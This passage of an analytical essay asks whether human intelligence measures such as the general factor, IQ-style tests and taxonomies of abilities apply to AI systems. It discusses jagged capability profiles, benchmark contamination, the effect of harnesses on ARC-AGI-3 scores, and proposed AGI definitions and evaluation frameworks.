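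Karpathy's contrast mixes a comparison between people of similar age with a comparison between children and adults. Among people of similar age, the average correlation between mental tests is only about 0.3, so "highly correlated" is an exaggeration. Nearly all of a child's abilities do improve with age, though not linearly, but AI systems also improve at most things together from one generation to the next. AI systems differ from children in how uneven their abilities are. A typical ten-year-old is ahead of a typical five-year-old and behind a typical adult in almost everything, while an AI system can be ahead of most adults in one subject and behind a child in another.

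The Indian Express illustrates this with two episodes. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

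The mistake is striking, but the evidence is weak. The Indian Express doesn't name the chatbots or say how often they gave that answer, and they may not have been the systems that solved the olympiad problems. The question is also a trick question. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive can usually do either, and people often get trick questions wrong when the wording suggests the wrong problem. Even a system that always failed this question might handle most other errands well.

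### Applying a known pattern to a new case

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) provides more systematic evidence by comparing four language models with earlier data from people. The task is a puzzle with seven levers and a door. On each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three working combinations.

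The puzzle has two versions. In one, a single lever unlocks three others, and any of those three allows the door to open. In the other, any of three levers unlocks the same final lever. The levers' positions and colours change from one puzzle to the next, but the pattern can stay the same. Xiang and colleagues tested whether the models could use a pattern they already knew by giving them the written solutions to an earlier puzzle of the same version.

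| | Attempts without an earlier puzzle | Attempts with one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19.3% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +10.5% |

Only the improvements for people and Gemini were statistically significant, and they came at different points. People who knew an earlier puzzle found their first solution in 5.0 attempts on average instead of 9.0, whereas none of the models found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini improved on the second solution, which took it 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models must solve part of the new puzzle before they can use the old pattern, and that the gap between people and AI is one of kind rather than degree.

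The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Without any help, Gemini needed 4.75 attempts to find its first solution, slightly fewer than people needed with help, so it had little room to improve. People had also learned the pattern by working through puzzles, while the models only read a description of the answers. The study does show a dissociation between solving a puzzle quickly and benefiting from an earlier one, since Gemini needed far fewer attempts than people in both conditions, but people gained more from an earlier puzzle than these models did.

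The models also differed in which version of the puzzle they solved more often. GPT-5.2 found all three solutions in every run of the first version but in only 67 percent of runs of the second. Claude found them in 68 percent of runs of the first and 87 percent of the second, while people succeeded 65 percent of the time in both. If the pattern is real, it is a double dissociation between two models on nearly identical tasks. But Claude had only about 30 runs per version, so the difference between its two scores could be due to chance.

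### Negative correlations in AwarenessBench

In the studies of ordinary benchmarks, nearly all the correlations across AI systems were positive. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much more mixed pattern. It tested 18 language models, released between March 2024 and August 2025, on 15 functions, which it groups under awareness of one's own thinking, oneself, other people and the situation. The correlations between functions range from −0.70 to 0.91.

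Fifteen functions have 105 correlations between them. With so many, the lowest would typically be around −0.57 in a sample of 18 models, even if the functions were completely unrelated. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because most of the negative correlations involve the same three functions. The way Li and colleagues measured the functions may explain more of it.

- **Meta-monitoring:** the model solves a mathematics problem that includes irrelevant information, then lists the conditions it used. Li and colleagues score the list only when the answer is correct. A stronger model solves more of the hard problems, so they score it on harder lists, which could lower its average.
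- **Meta-reporting:** the model rates its own thinking on a questionnaire designed for people. A high score shows that it rates itself highly, not that it is right to.
- **Self-image:** the model answers questions such as its favourite flower ten times in separate conversations. Always naming the same flower scores 100, and splitting the answers evenly between two scores 50.

The last two don't have correct answers, so it is doubtful whether they measure abilities. Nobody would expect people who always name the same favourite flower to be better at arithmetic. The negative correlations therefore show that a positive manifold depends on which measures researchers include, and that some measures called "cognitive" don't belong to it. They don't show that learning one skill makes AI systems worse at another.

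Li and colleagues also gave part of the benchmark to 36 people. They report that humans are tightly clustered while models are widely scattered, but their data give no reason to think that people are more alike than models. On the average function, the human scores spanned 9.4 points and the models' scores 45.3. However, the human scores are the averages of three groups of 12 people, and averages vary much less than individual scores. If individual people varied as much as individual models, and the groups didn't otherwise differ, the three group averages would span about a seventh of the models' range, and they actually spanned about a fifth.

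The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18 percent on metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and by 51 percent on self-awareness, although the best model slightly outscored all three groups overall. Part of the human lead on self-awareness comes from Li and colleagues' assumption that people can always recognise their own writing. They gave every human group 100 percent on this task without testing them, because all three people in a pilot had got full marks.

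### Leading models that swap places

The best models of late 2026 also change places from one benchmark to the next. Hindustan Times gives these scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5 | 61.2 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4 | 53.9 | — | 51.4 |
| RoboDojo (robot control) | 29.8 | — | 27.6 | 64.9 |

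Astra scores 4.3 points higher than Carbon in programming but 12.5 points lower in business workflows. Fable 5.2 also scores higher than Carbon in programming, by 8.7 points, and lower in business workflows, by 2.5 points.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an industry newsletter, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a benchmark covering 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but did badly at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks, only about 19 per field, so a few tasks can change a model's result in one field by chance.

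If each of two models outscores the other on a different test, and the differences are real, no single quantity can explain their scores, as with H.M. and K.F. Some reported differences may not be real. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, and the two models ran at different reasoning settings.

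Real reversals can also occur when there is a strong general factor. If scores on two benchmarks are normally distributed and correlate at r, the chance that two randomly chosen systems rank in opposite orders on them is arccos(r)/π, which falls from one half with no correlation to zero with a perfect one. With r = 0.75, about the average in the sample of 156 language models, 23 percent of pairs swap places, compared with 41 percent at r = 0.29, the average for human tests. Leading models will swap places more than 23 percent of the time, because their overall abilities are so similar that small differences in particular skills decide the order.

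### ARC-AGI-3, where the gap closed within six months

Early in 2026, one of the clearest gaps between people and AI was on the third version of François Chollet's puzzle benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out by playing what the controls do and how to win. At release in March, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, while the foundation reported a human score of 100 percent.

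The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. To score a model on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly strong human player took by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the human took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. A person who completed every level but took twice as many actions as the baseline player would score 25 percent. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

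| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two September set-ups are different harnesses, the software that shows a model each new situation and carries out the action it selects. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

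OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. In July, OpenAI found that when it kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

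OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed that the effect can be large. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. H.M. would probably have struggled with a long, unfamiliar game too, and it would have been wrong to blame his reasoning. Part of the apparent weakness in learning was a weakness in remembering, which the test had partly created.

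The foundation reasonably argues for keeping the standard harness because a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and because a shared set-up lets people compare models from different companies. On this view, the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores measures how well it takes notes. Note-taking is a real skill, but a narrower one than learning an unfamiliar game.

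Another kind of harness contains strategies that people wrote for particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and use the controls. The second shows that the harness didn't help it learn games in general.

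The choice of harness can't explain the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent, because both scores come from the standard approach. The models must have improved, but it isn't clear how broadly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain and describes targeted training as a plausible reason. Google's Gemini 3 had probably met many puzzles from an earlier ARC benchmark in training, because it used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours while solving one, without being told it. The foundation designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

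The new scores also count against some earlier explanations of the gap. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It argues that reasoning models do well where they know enough about a field and a computer can check their answers, and that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. The claim about humans is too strong. When psychologists ask people to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers on cards, most choose the wrong cards, but many more succeed when the same problem is about checking drinkers' ages. The paper may be right about models, but Astra's success on unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with its explanation unless that success came from targeted training.

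ARC Prize had also expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could complete the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But within six months, Astra's performance had shown that the March result wasn't evidence of a permanent difference between human and machine intelligence.

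### How jagged profiles fit with a general factor

AI systems have a stronger general factor than people and also more jagged profiles, and these two facts are compatible. For example, suppose three models take two tests, X and Y, on which the average person scores 50.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Average person | 50 | 50 |

Across the models, the correlation between X and Y is exactly 1, because models that are better at X are better at Y by a proportional amount. One factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores above the average person on X and below the average person on Y.

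The correlation between two tests depends only on how far each model's scores are from the models' average on each test. If every model gained 40 points on Y, the correlation would still be 1, but all three would match or beat the average person on both tests. So when models score above the average person on one test and below on another, that is not evidence against a general factor.

When AI systems are scored relative to one another, their profiles are more even than people's. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.75, about one system in 200 would have scores on them that differ by at least two standard deviations. At the human correlation of 0.3, about one person in 11 would have a gap that large. Much of this difference probably arises because the systems being compared range from very weak to very strong. Still, Karpathy's description is right only if AI abilities are measured on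 a human scale.

The same distinction applies to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes Epoch AI testing six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index. The index can rank models correctly even if the best one falls short of what a particular job requires.

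### Whether jaggedness only reflects a human yardstick

If AI systems are measured against people, critics can object that jaggedness isn't a property of the systems at all. Psychologists set the average score on each part of an IQ test to the same number, so the average person has a flat profile by definition, and any agent with different strengths will look jagged in comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point, that an intelligence can be strange without being deficient. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also calls AI "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

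The comparison is easily reversed by scoring people against the three models. The models average 75 on X and 20 on Y, with standard deviations of 15 and 10. On a scale based on these figures, the average person is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean on X and 3 above it on Y, so people would have the jagged profile.

The objection is correct about profiles, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on a human scale. GPT-6 Astra beats Gemini 4 Carbon at programming and loses to it at office work, and GPT-5.2 gets different results on the two versions of the lever puzzle. Neither comparison uses a human score. They show that AI systems have different strengths from one another, although they are much less dramatic than the contrast between an olympiad medal and the car left at home.

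Another kind of unevenness would be surprising in any agent, because one ability includes the other. Long multiplication includes addition, so an agent that multiplied correctly by the usual method but couldn't add would need explaining. But solving an olympiad problem doesn't include knowing that a car has to be at the repair shop, and people expect these two abilities to go together only because they do in humans.

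The human scale is still right for many practical decisions. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A hospital that hires a doctor with excellent exam results doesn't test whether the doctor can find the right ward, but it couldn't safely skip that test with a jagged system.

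## Human tests and human lists of abilities applied to machines

An intelligence test takes an hour or two, yet schools and employers use the result to predict how someone will do over several years. This works because human abilities correlate, so performance on a few tasks helps predict performance on many others. Researchers have given the same tests to machines, and some have used the whole list of human abilities to decide what a machine should be able to do. Both groups need evidence that the tests and lists that work for people also work for machines.

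### Why an IQ score predicts abilities outside the test

Suppose that a battery has n subtests, and that all mental tests, inside and outside the battery, correlate with one another at r. The total score then correlates with any outside test at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, a single subtest correlates with the outside test at 0.30, and the total of ten subtests at 0.49. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, should therefore score about one standard deviation above average on an outside test they have never seen, even if it resembles nothing in the battery. If r were 0, the total would not predict the outside score, however many subtests the battery had.

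In 1927 Spearman concluded that the choice of questions hardly matters for measuring g, as long as each kind of question correlates well with g. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". This is why IQ tests can consist of tasks that no job requires, such as completing abstract patterns.

The correlations found in people may not hold for a machine, and the strong correlations across AI systems can't replace them. A human test may well predict how a machine ranks among other machines, but a machine with an IQ of 130 may not be able to do what people with that IQ can do.

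In 2024, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues at Google gave several language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Most models reached at least the 99.5th percentile of human scores at holding and rearranging letters and numbers. Those that could process pictures scored between the 0.1th and the 10th percentile in visual reasoning. If the two abilities correlated at 0.3 in people, only about one person in 900 would have a gap that large. These models are now obsolete, but their results show why it is unsafe to assume that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. A tester who used only the letter and number tasks would have expected good results in visual reasoning.

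### When equal scores mean different abilities

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. A spelling test in which pupils can see each other's answers has little construct validity, because the scores partly reflect where each pupil sits. Evidence of construct validity comes from a particular population, so a test that measures reasoning in adults may measure something else in children or programs.

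Measurement invariance is a condition for comparing two populations' test scores. It holds when test-takers with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever population they belong to. If it fails, equal scores can reflect different abilities.

For example, suppose a reasoning test has 20 questions about words and 20 about patterns. The chance of answering correctly depends on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

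1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

All 40 questions have a difficulty of 0 for people. For a machine, the pattern questions also have a difficulty of 0, but the word questions have a difficulty of −3, because the machine was trained on so much text that it can answer them with little reasoning.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 0 | −1.5 |
| Word questions correct, out of 20 | 10 | 16.4 |
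| Pattern questions correct, out of 20 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Total, out of 40 | 20 | 20 |

The person and the machine have equal totals, although the machine reasons much worse. On a new test with only pattern questions, the person would get 50 percent right and the machine 18 percent.

A tester who compared scores on the two kinds of question would notice that something was wrong, but couldn't tell what. Suppose instead that the word questions are equally hard for both, but the machine has trouble making out the pictures in the pattern questions, so their difficulty rises to 3 for the machine. A machine with an ability of +1.5 would then get exactly the same results, 16.4 and 3.6. Under this explanation the machine is a better reasoner than the person, while under the first it is a worse one.

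More questions of the same kinds wouldn't help, but the tester could describe the patterns in text. The pattern score would then rise to 16.4 if the pictures were the only obstacle and stay at 3.6 if the machine reasoned badly. When psychologists compare two groups of people, they usually look for questions that work the same way in both and use them as a reference. Such questions are much harder to identify with confidence when one group consists of programs.

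### Detterman's challenge and contaminated tests

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy!, and Douglas Detterman, the founding editor of the journal Intelligence, responded with a challenge. He offered to have a new battery of intelligence tests made specially for a computer, to give it a real IQ score. The programmers would know in advance which types of question to expect at the first level of the challenge, but not at the second. Detterman thought only a computer that passed the second level could count as truly intelligent.

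The first level was easier than it sounds. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored close to the human average on several published IQ tests. It used separate routines for common types of question, the kind of program Legg and Hutter warned about. In 2012, Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied to Detterman that a battery made for computers might work like a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would select the types of question that machines happened to do badly on that year.

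Language models have made Detterman's second level more relevant, because a model may have learned a test's questions and answers from its training text even if its developers don't know what the test contains. Researchers call this contamination. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychological tests are especially vulnerable because they are short and the training data probably includes them or close imitations. A model that had memorised half of a 36-question test and could solve a third of the other questions would score 24, or 67 percent, which is twice its real success rate.

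A secret test battery with new types of question would remove most of this problem, but it would not establish measurement invariance, because new questions can also be easier or harder for a machine for reasons unrelated to the ability.

### Performance, competence and two kinds of error

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence hasn't forgotten any grammar. The distinction also applies to tests of machines, whose performance can be better or worse than their competence.

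A machine can pass a test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. Prunty and colleagues give the example of stories that psychologists use to test whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. A model may answer correctly because the story resembles others in its training data, and then fail when the situation is new. A tester who concludes from the correct answer that the model understands other minds has assumed that answering correctly requires this understanding, which may be nearly true for children.

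The opposite error is to deny that a machine has an ability because it fails a test designed for people. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms. In the first, testers overlook an obstacle to the machine's performance that is unrelated to the ability. In the second, they accept that the machine succeeds but dismiss its method because it differs from the one people use.

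A clear case of the first form is a comparison of people and language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Earlier research had found that people handled such sentences more reliably than models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When he gave large models a short prompt with much less information than the human training, they consistently did better than the people had. The prompt was too short to teach them grammar, so the earlier failure was mostly due to the test conditions.

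In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied an example of the second form, a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, by turning them into rotations. People don't add this way, but the method is correct, and it would be strange to deny that the network can do this kind of addition. An unfamiliar method is a reason for doubt only if it fails in cases where the ability should work, as a memorised list of answers would.

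Ordinary features of test design can also make scores a poor measure of competence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that become harder only because each question bundles many easy steps. A model that gets 95 percent of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time, although the bundle requires no better understanding of addition. Multiple choice can instead raise scores, since a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

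### Defining AGI by a list of human abilities

Some researchers have adopted a whole taxonomy of human abilities instead of a particular test. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. They argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so they take their list of skills from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy. They group the skills into ten domains, score each domain out of ten points, and add up the scores.

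| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Both models are out of date, but the table shows the main advantage of the method. It reveals that neither model could store anything new in the long term, which an average over popular benchmarks would probably not have shown. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it also helps that psychologists drew up the taxonomy before the dispute about AGI began, so developers can't quietly drop a domain after their system does badly in it. The paper also notes that other choices,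 such as how to adapt the tests and how much weight to give each domain, are specific to AI and were made later, and that the definition requires success in every domain but not in unfamiliar conditions.

The most common objection is to how the domain scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average because a very high score in one domain can hide the complete absence of another ability. Henry Molaison, the patient who could form almost no lasting new memories, might have lost only about ten points on this scale, although he needed care for the rest of his life. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would instead give GPT-5 zero, the same as a system that could do nothing. This seems too harsh, since a notebook or a database can partly make up for a missing memory.

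Equal weights are only a convention. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same taxonomy but gives half of the total to sensory and motor skill, because of evidence that the body is central to human thinking. A system with no marks in that domain and full marks in all the others would score 50 percent. With Hendrycks and colleagues' weights, a system that could neither see nor hear could still score 80 percent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scales therefore applies even when everyone starts from the same human list.

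The list itself is open to objection because its divisions come from data on people. Psychologists separate fluid reasoning from crystallised knowledge partly because the two change differently with age. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that fluid abilities peak in early adulthood and then decline, while knowledge stays stable or grows well into old age. A model doesn't age, so this reason for the division doesn't apply to it. The division could still be useful for machines, but researchers would have to show that with data from machines.

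Processing speed is the clearest example of a human ability that doesn't suit machines. It is a fairly stable trait in people, but the same model runs faster on better chips, so it could gain points towards AGI without any change in what it can do. Zhou and colleagues consider neither processing speed nor working memory very informative about AI systems, and together these account for 20 of the 100 points.

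### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

A group at Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology and neuroscience in general rather than a single taxonomy. (Ryan Burnell had also led the 2023 factor study of 29 language models, and Shane Legg is among the co-authors.) Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

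- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses, or from text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters for the task.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
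- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back a first response, and switching between approaches.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for artificial systems, and that such systems will have abilities people lack. They adjust the list accordingly. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because those mechanisms may be specific to the human brain, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also include direct perception of text, which people can read only with their eyes or fingers.

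Under the proposed procedure, testers give a system many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

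This avoids the problem of weights, and equal conditions guard against the mistake that Lampinen found. It is less clear what level a system should reach. Burnell and colleagues describe one hypothetical system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties correlated at 0.3 in people, only about 4 percent of adults would do so, and even at 0.5 only 9 percent would, so this standard is harder to meet than it sounds. A machine would need to be more even across the faculties than most people, as well as reasonably good at all of them.

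The framework doesn't yet predict anything about unseen tasks. Burnell and colleagues published it with profiles of imaginary systems, and they say the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps. They expect a system that is weak in one faculty to fail at some things most people can do. For example, one that can't plan should struggle with long tasks. They accept that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and that a company should also test a system on the work it will do.

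### Rating tasks by the demands they make

Zhou and colleagues started from the tasks instead, writing scales for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and modelling other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for each level. GPT-4o then used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

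A model's score for an ability is the level of demand for that ability at which the model succeeds half the time. This level is read from an S-shaped curve fitted to the model's success rate at each level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, an openly available model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

The model answered 62 percent of those questions correctly. Adding many more copies of the level 5 questions would lower that percentage below 40, but wouldn't change the model's success rate at each level or its ability score of 4.3. That score also doesn't depend on which other models researchers have tested, whereas the factors in a factor analysis can change with each new model added to the sample. The method therefore doesn't require a positive manifold among people or machines. It still uses some human concepts, since the list of demands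 comes partly from human psychology.

The demand ratings help explain results that look contradictory. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in the version published in Nature, describe a small reasoning model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, but only 13.3 percent on the harder part of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems. The creators of both benchmarks describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning, so someone could cite the first score to argue that the model can reason, or the second to argue that it can't. Typical GSM8K questions make demands of 2 or less on the three abilities, while those in the harder part of OlymMATH reach about 4 and sometimes 5.

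The same model scored lower on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, than on the easier part of OlymMATH (59.1 against 61.8 percent), although GPQA requires less reasoning. The ratings show that GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so it does not test reasoning alone. Zhou and colleagues find that many benchmarks have this problem or contain too few levels of difficulty to measure an ability properly.

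To predict how a model will perform, they train a simple program on that model's past results, with the demand ratings as its only information about each question. The program estimates the chance that the model will answer a new question correctly. On benchmarks not used in training, its estimates were better than those of programs that worked from the text of the questions. According to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was better than a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters at telling future successes from failures, and its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates.

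This is the best evidence from any of these approaches that a profile of abilities can predict success on unfamiliar questions. But those questions still came from text benchmarks much like the others. The predictions were also better than those of rival methods but may still not be accurate enough for a particular use, and a model could fail at an errand for a reason that none of the 18 scales covers.

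### From benchmark questions to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied the method to ordinary work. They measured basic abilities that employers take for granted in adults, such as remembering what happened earlier in the day, rather than the skills that distinguish one job applicant from another.

The researchers used 19,535 benchmark questions, which two language models had rated for 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the raters disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because difficult questions tended to require several abilities. They then tested six models from Google and OpenAI. To estimate the models' abilities, they assumed that success depends mostly on the weakest ability a question requires, much as in process overlap theory.

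All six models had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, practical reasoning about actions, and tracking objects that are out of sight. The size of these differences depends heavily on the assumptions. Average accuracy was 59.0 percent on questions requiring factual memory and 45.8 percent on those requiring object tracking, yet the estimates of the two abilities differ by a factor of about 200. The estimate for object tracking was also hard to separate from the others.

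In a survey of what jobs require, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each. Each model's score for an activity was the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport with clients. The employees gave most of the points to planning, memory and language in nearly every activity, so the order of the models hardly changed from one activity to another. For these six models, a single overall score would have led to almost the same recommendations.

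Prunty and colleagues describe the results as a way to choose which systems to try first, not as estimates of how often they will succeed. An employee's points show how important an ability is to a job, but not what level of it the job requires. A job could depend mainly on planning and still need only simple plans, which all six models might manage.

They tested the statistical method on 20 simulated models whose abilities they knew. It correctly identified the more suitable of two models 90 percent of the time. However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so the figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform for real jobs, and they haven't yet compared the scores with results at work. They also recognise that employees describe what a task demands of a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, for instance, while a model may produce the same code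 mainly by recognising familiar patterns. A method that starts from tasks can therefore still depend on human assumptions.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop measuring intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence benchmarks: that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that a real inner capacity explains success (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

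As evidence, they compare language models' results on ARC, François Chollet's puzzle benchmark, with those on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that did better on one was not necessarily better on the other, so the two are not interchangeable. But this is weak evidence against a common ability, because people's votes also depend on style and tone, and correlations tend to be weak among leading models of similar strength.

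They define generality as a system's average performance over tasks drawn from some distribution, and show that averaging over n independently drawn tasks reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n. If a system's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, one task gives an estimate of its average with a typical error of 20 points, 16 tasks reduce the error to 5, and 100 tasks reduce it to 2.

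The final form of their bound is too optimistic because it treats adding questions within a task as equivalent to adding tasks. It omits a term, included in an intermediate step, that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. With only four tasks, the error in this example stays at 10 points or more, even with a million questions in each. Adding a new kind of task to a benchmark is therefore often more useful than adding another thousand questions of the same kind.

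Dhar and colleagues also want to distinguish systems with the same average, since one may fail only at the hardest tasks and another at some easy ones. They therefore plot success against difficulty and use the inverse of the spread of successes as a second measure of generality. But their formula gives 1.22 to a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, and only 0.24 to one that solves every task up to difficulty 6. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, but it scores lower because its successes are more spread out. It would make more sense to measure how sharply success falls off near a system's limit, which would give both systems the same score.

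They expect some readers to object that intelligence must be real because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. They reply, as Thomson did, that overlapping demands can produce these correlations without any single capacity. They are right that a tester doesn't need to believe in an inner capacity, but may still need the correlations. An average over tasks predicts the average over more tasks from the same distribution, but it predicts success on a particular task only if that task has something in common with those already tested.

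A company could test a system on 50 tasks chosen at random from its own work. With the same variation as before, it would know the system's average success rate on the rest of that work to within about 3 points. The average would not apply to a kind of work that the sample wasn't drawn from, so the company would have to test the system on that work directly or find out what the work demands.

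## What the human pattern can predict about AI progress

Forecasters can't test the AI systems they have to judge, because nobody has built them yet. One of their main questions is whether the abilities of these systems will rise together. If they do, developers who set out to make a system better at programming may also make it better at chemistry or fraud. Both sides of this debate have used the correlations between human abilities as evidence.

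### Alexander's argument from correlated abilities

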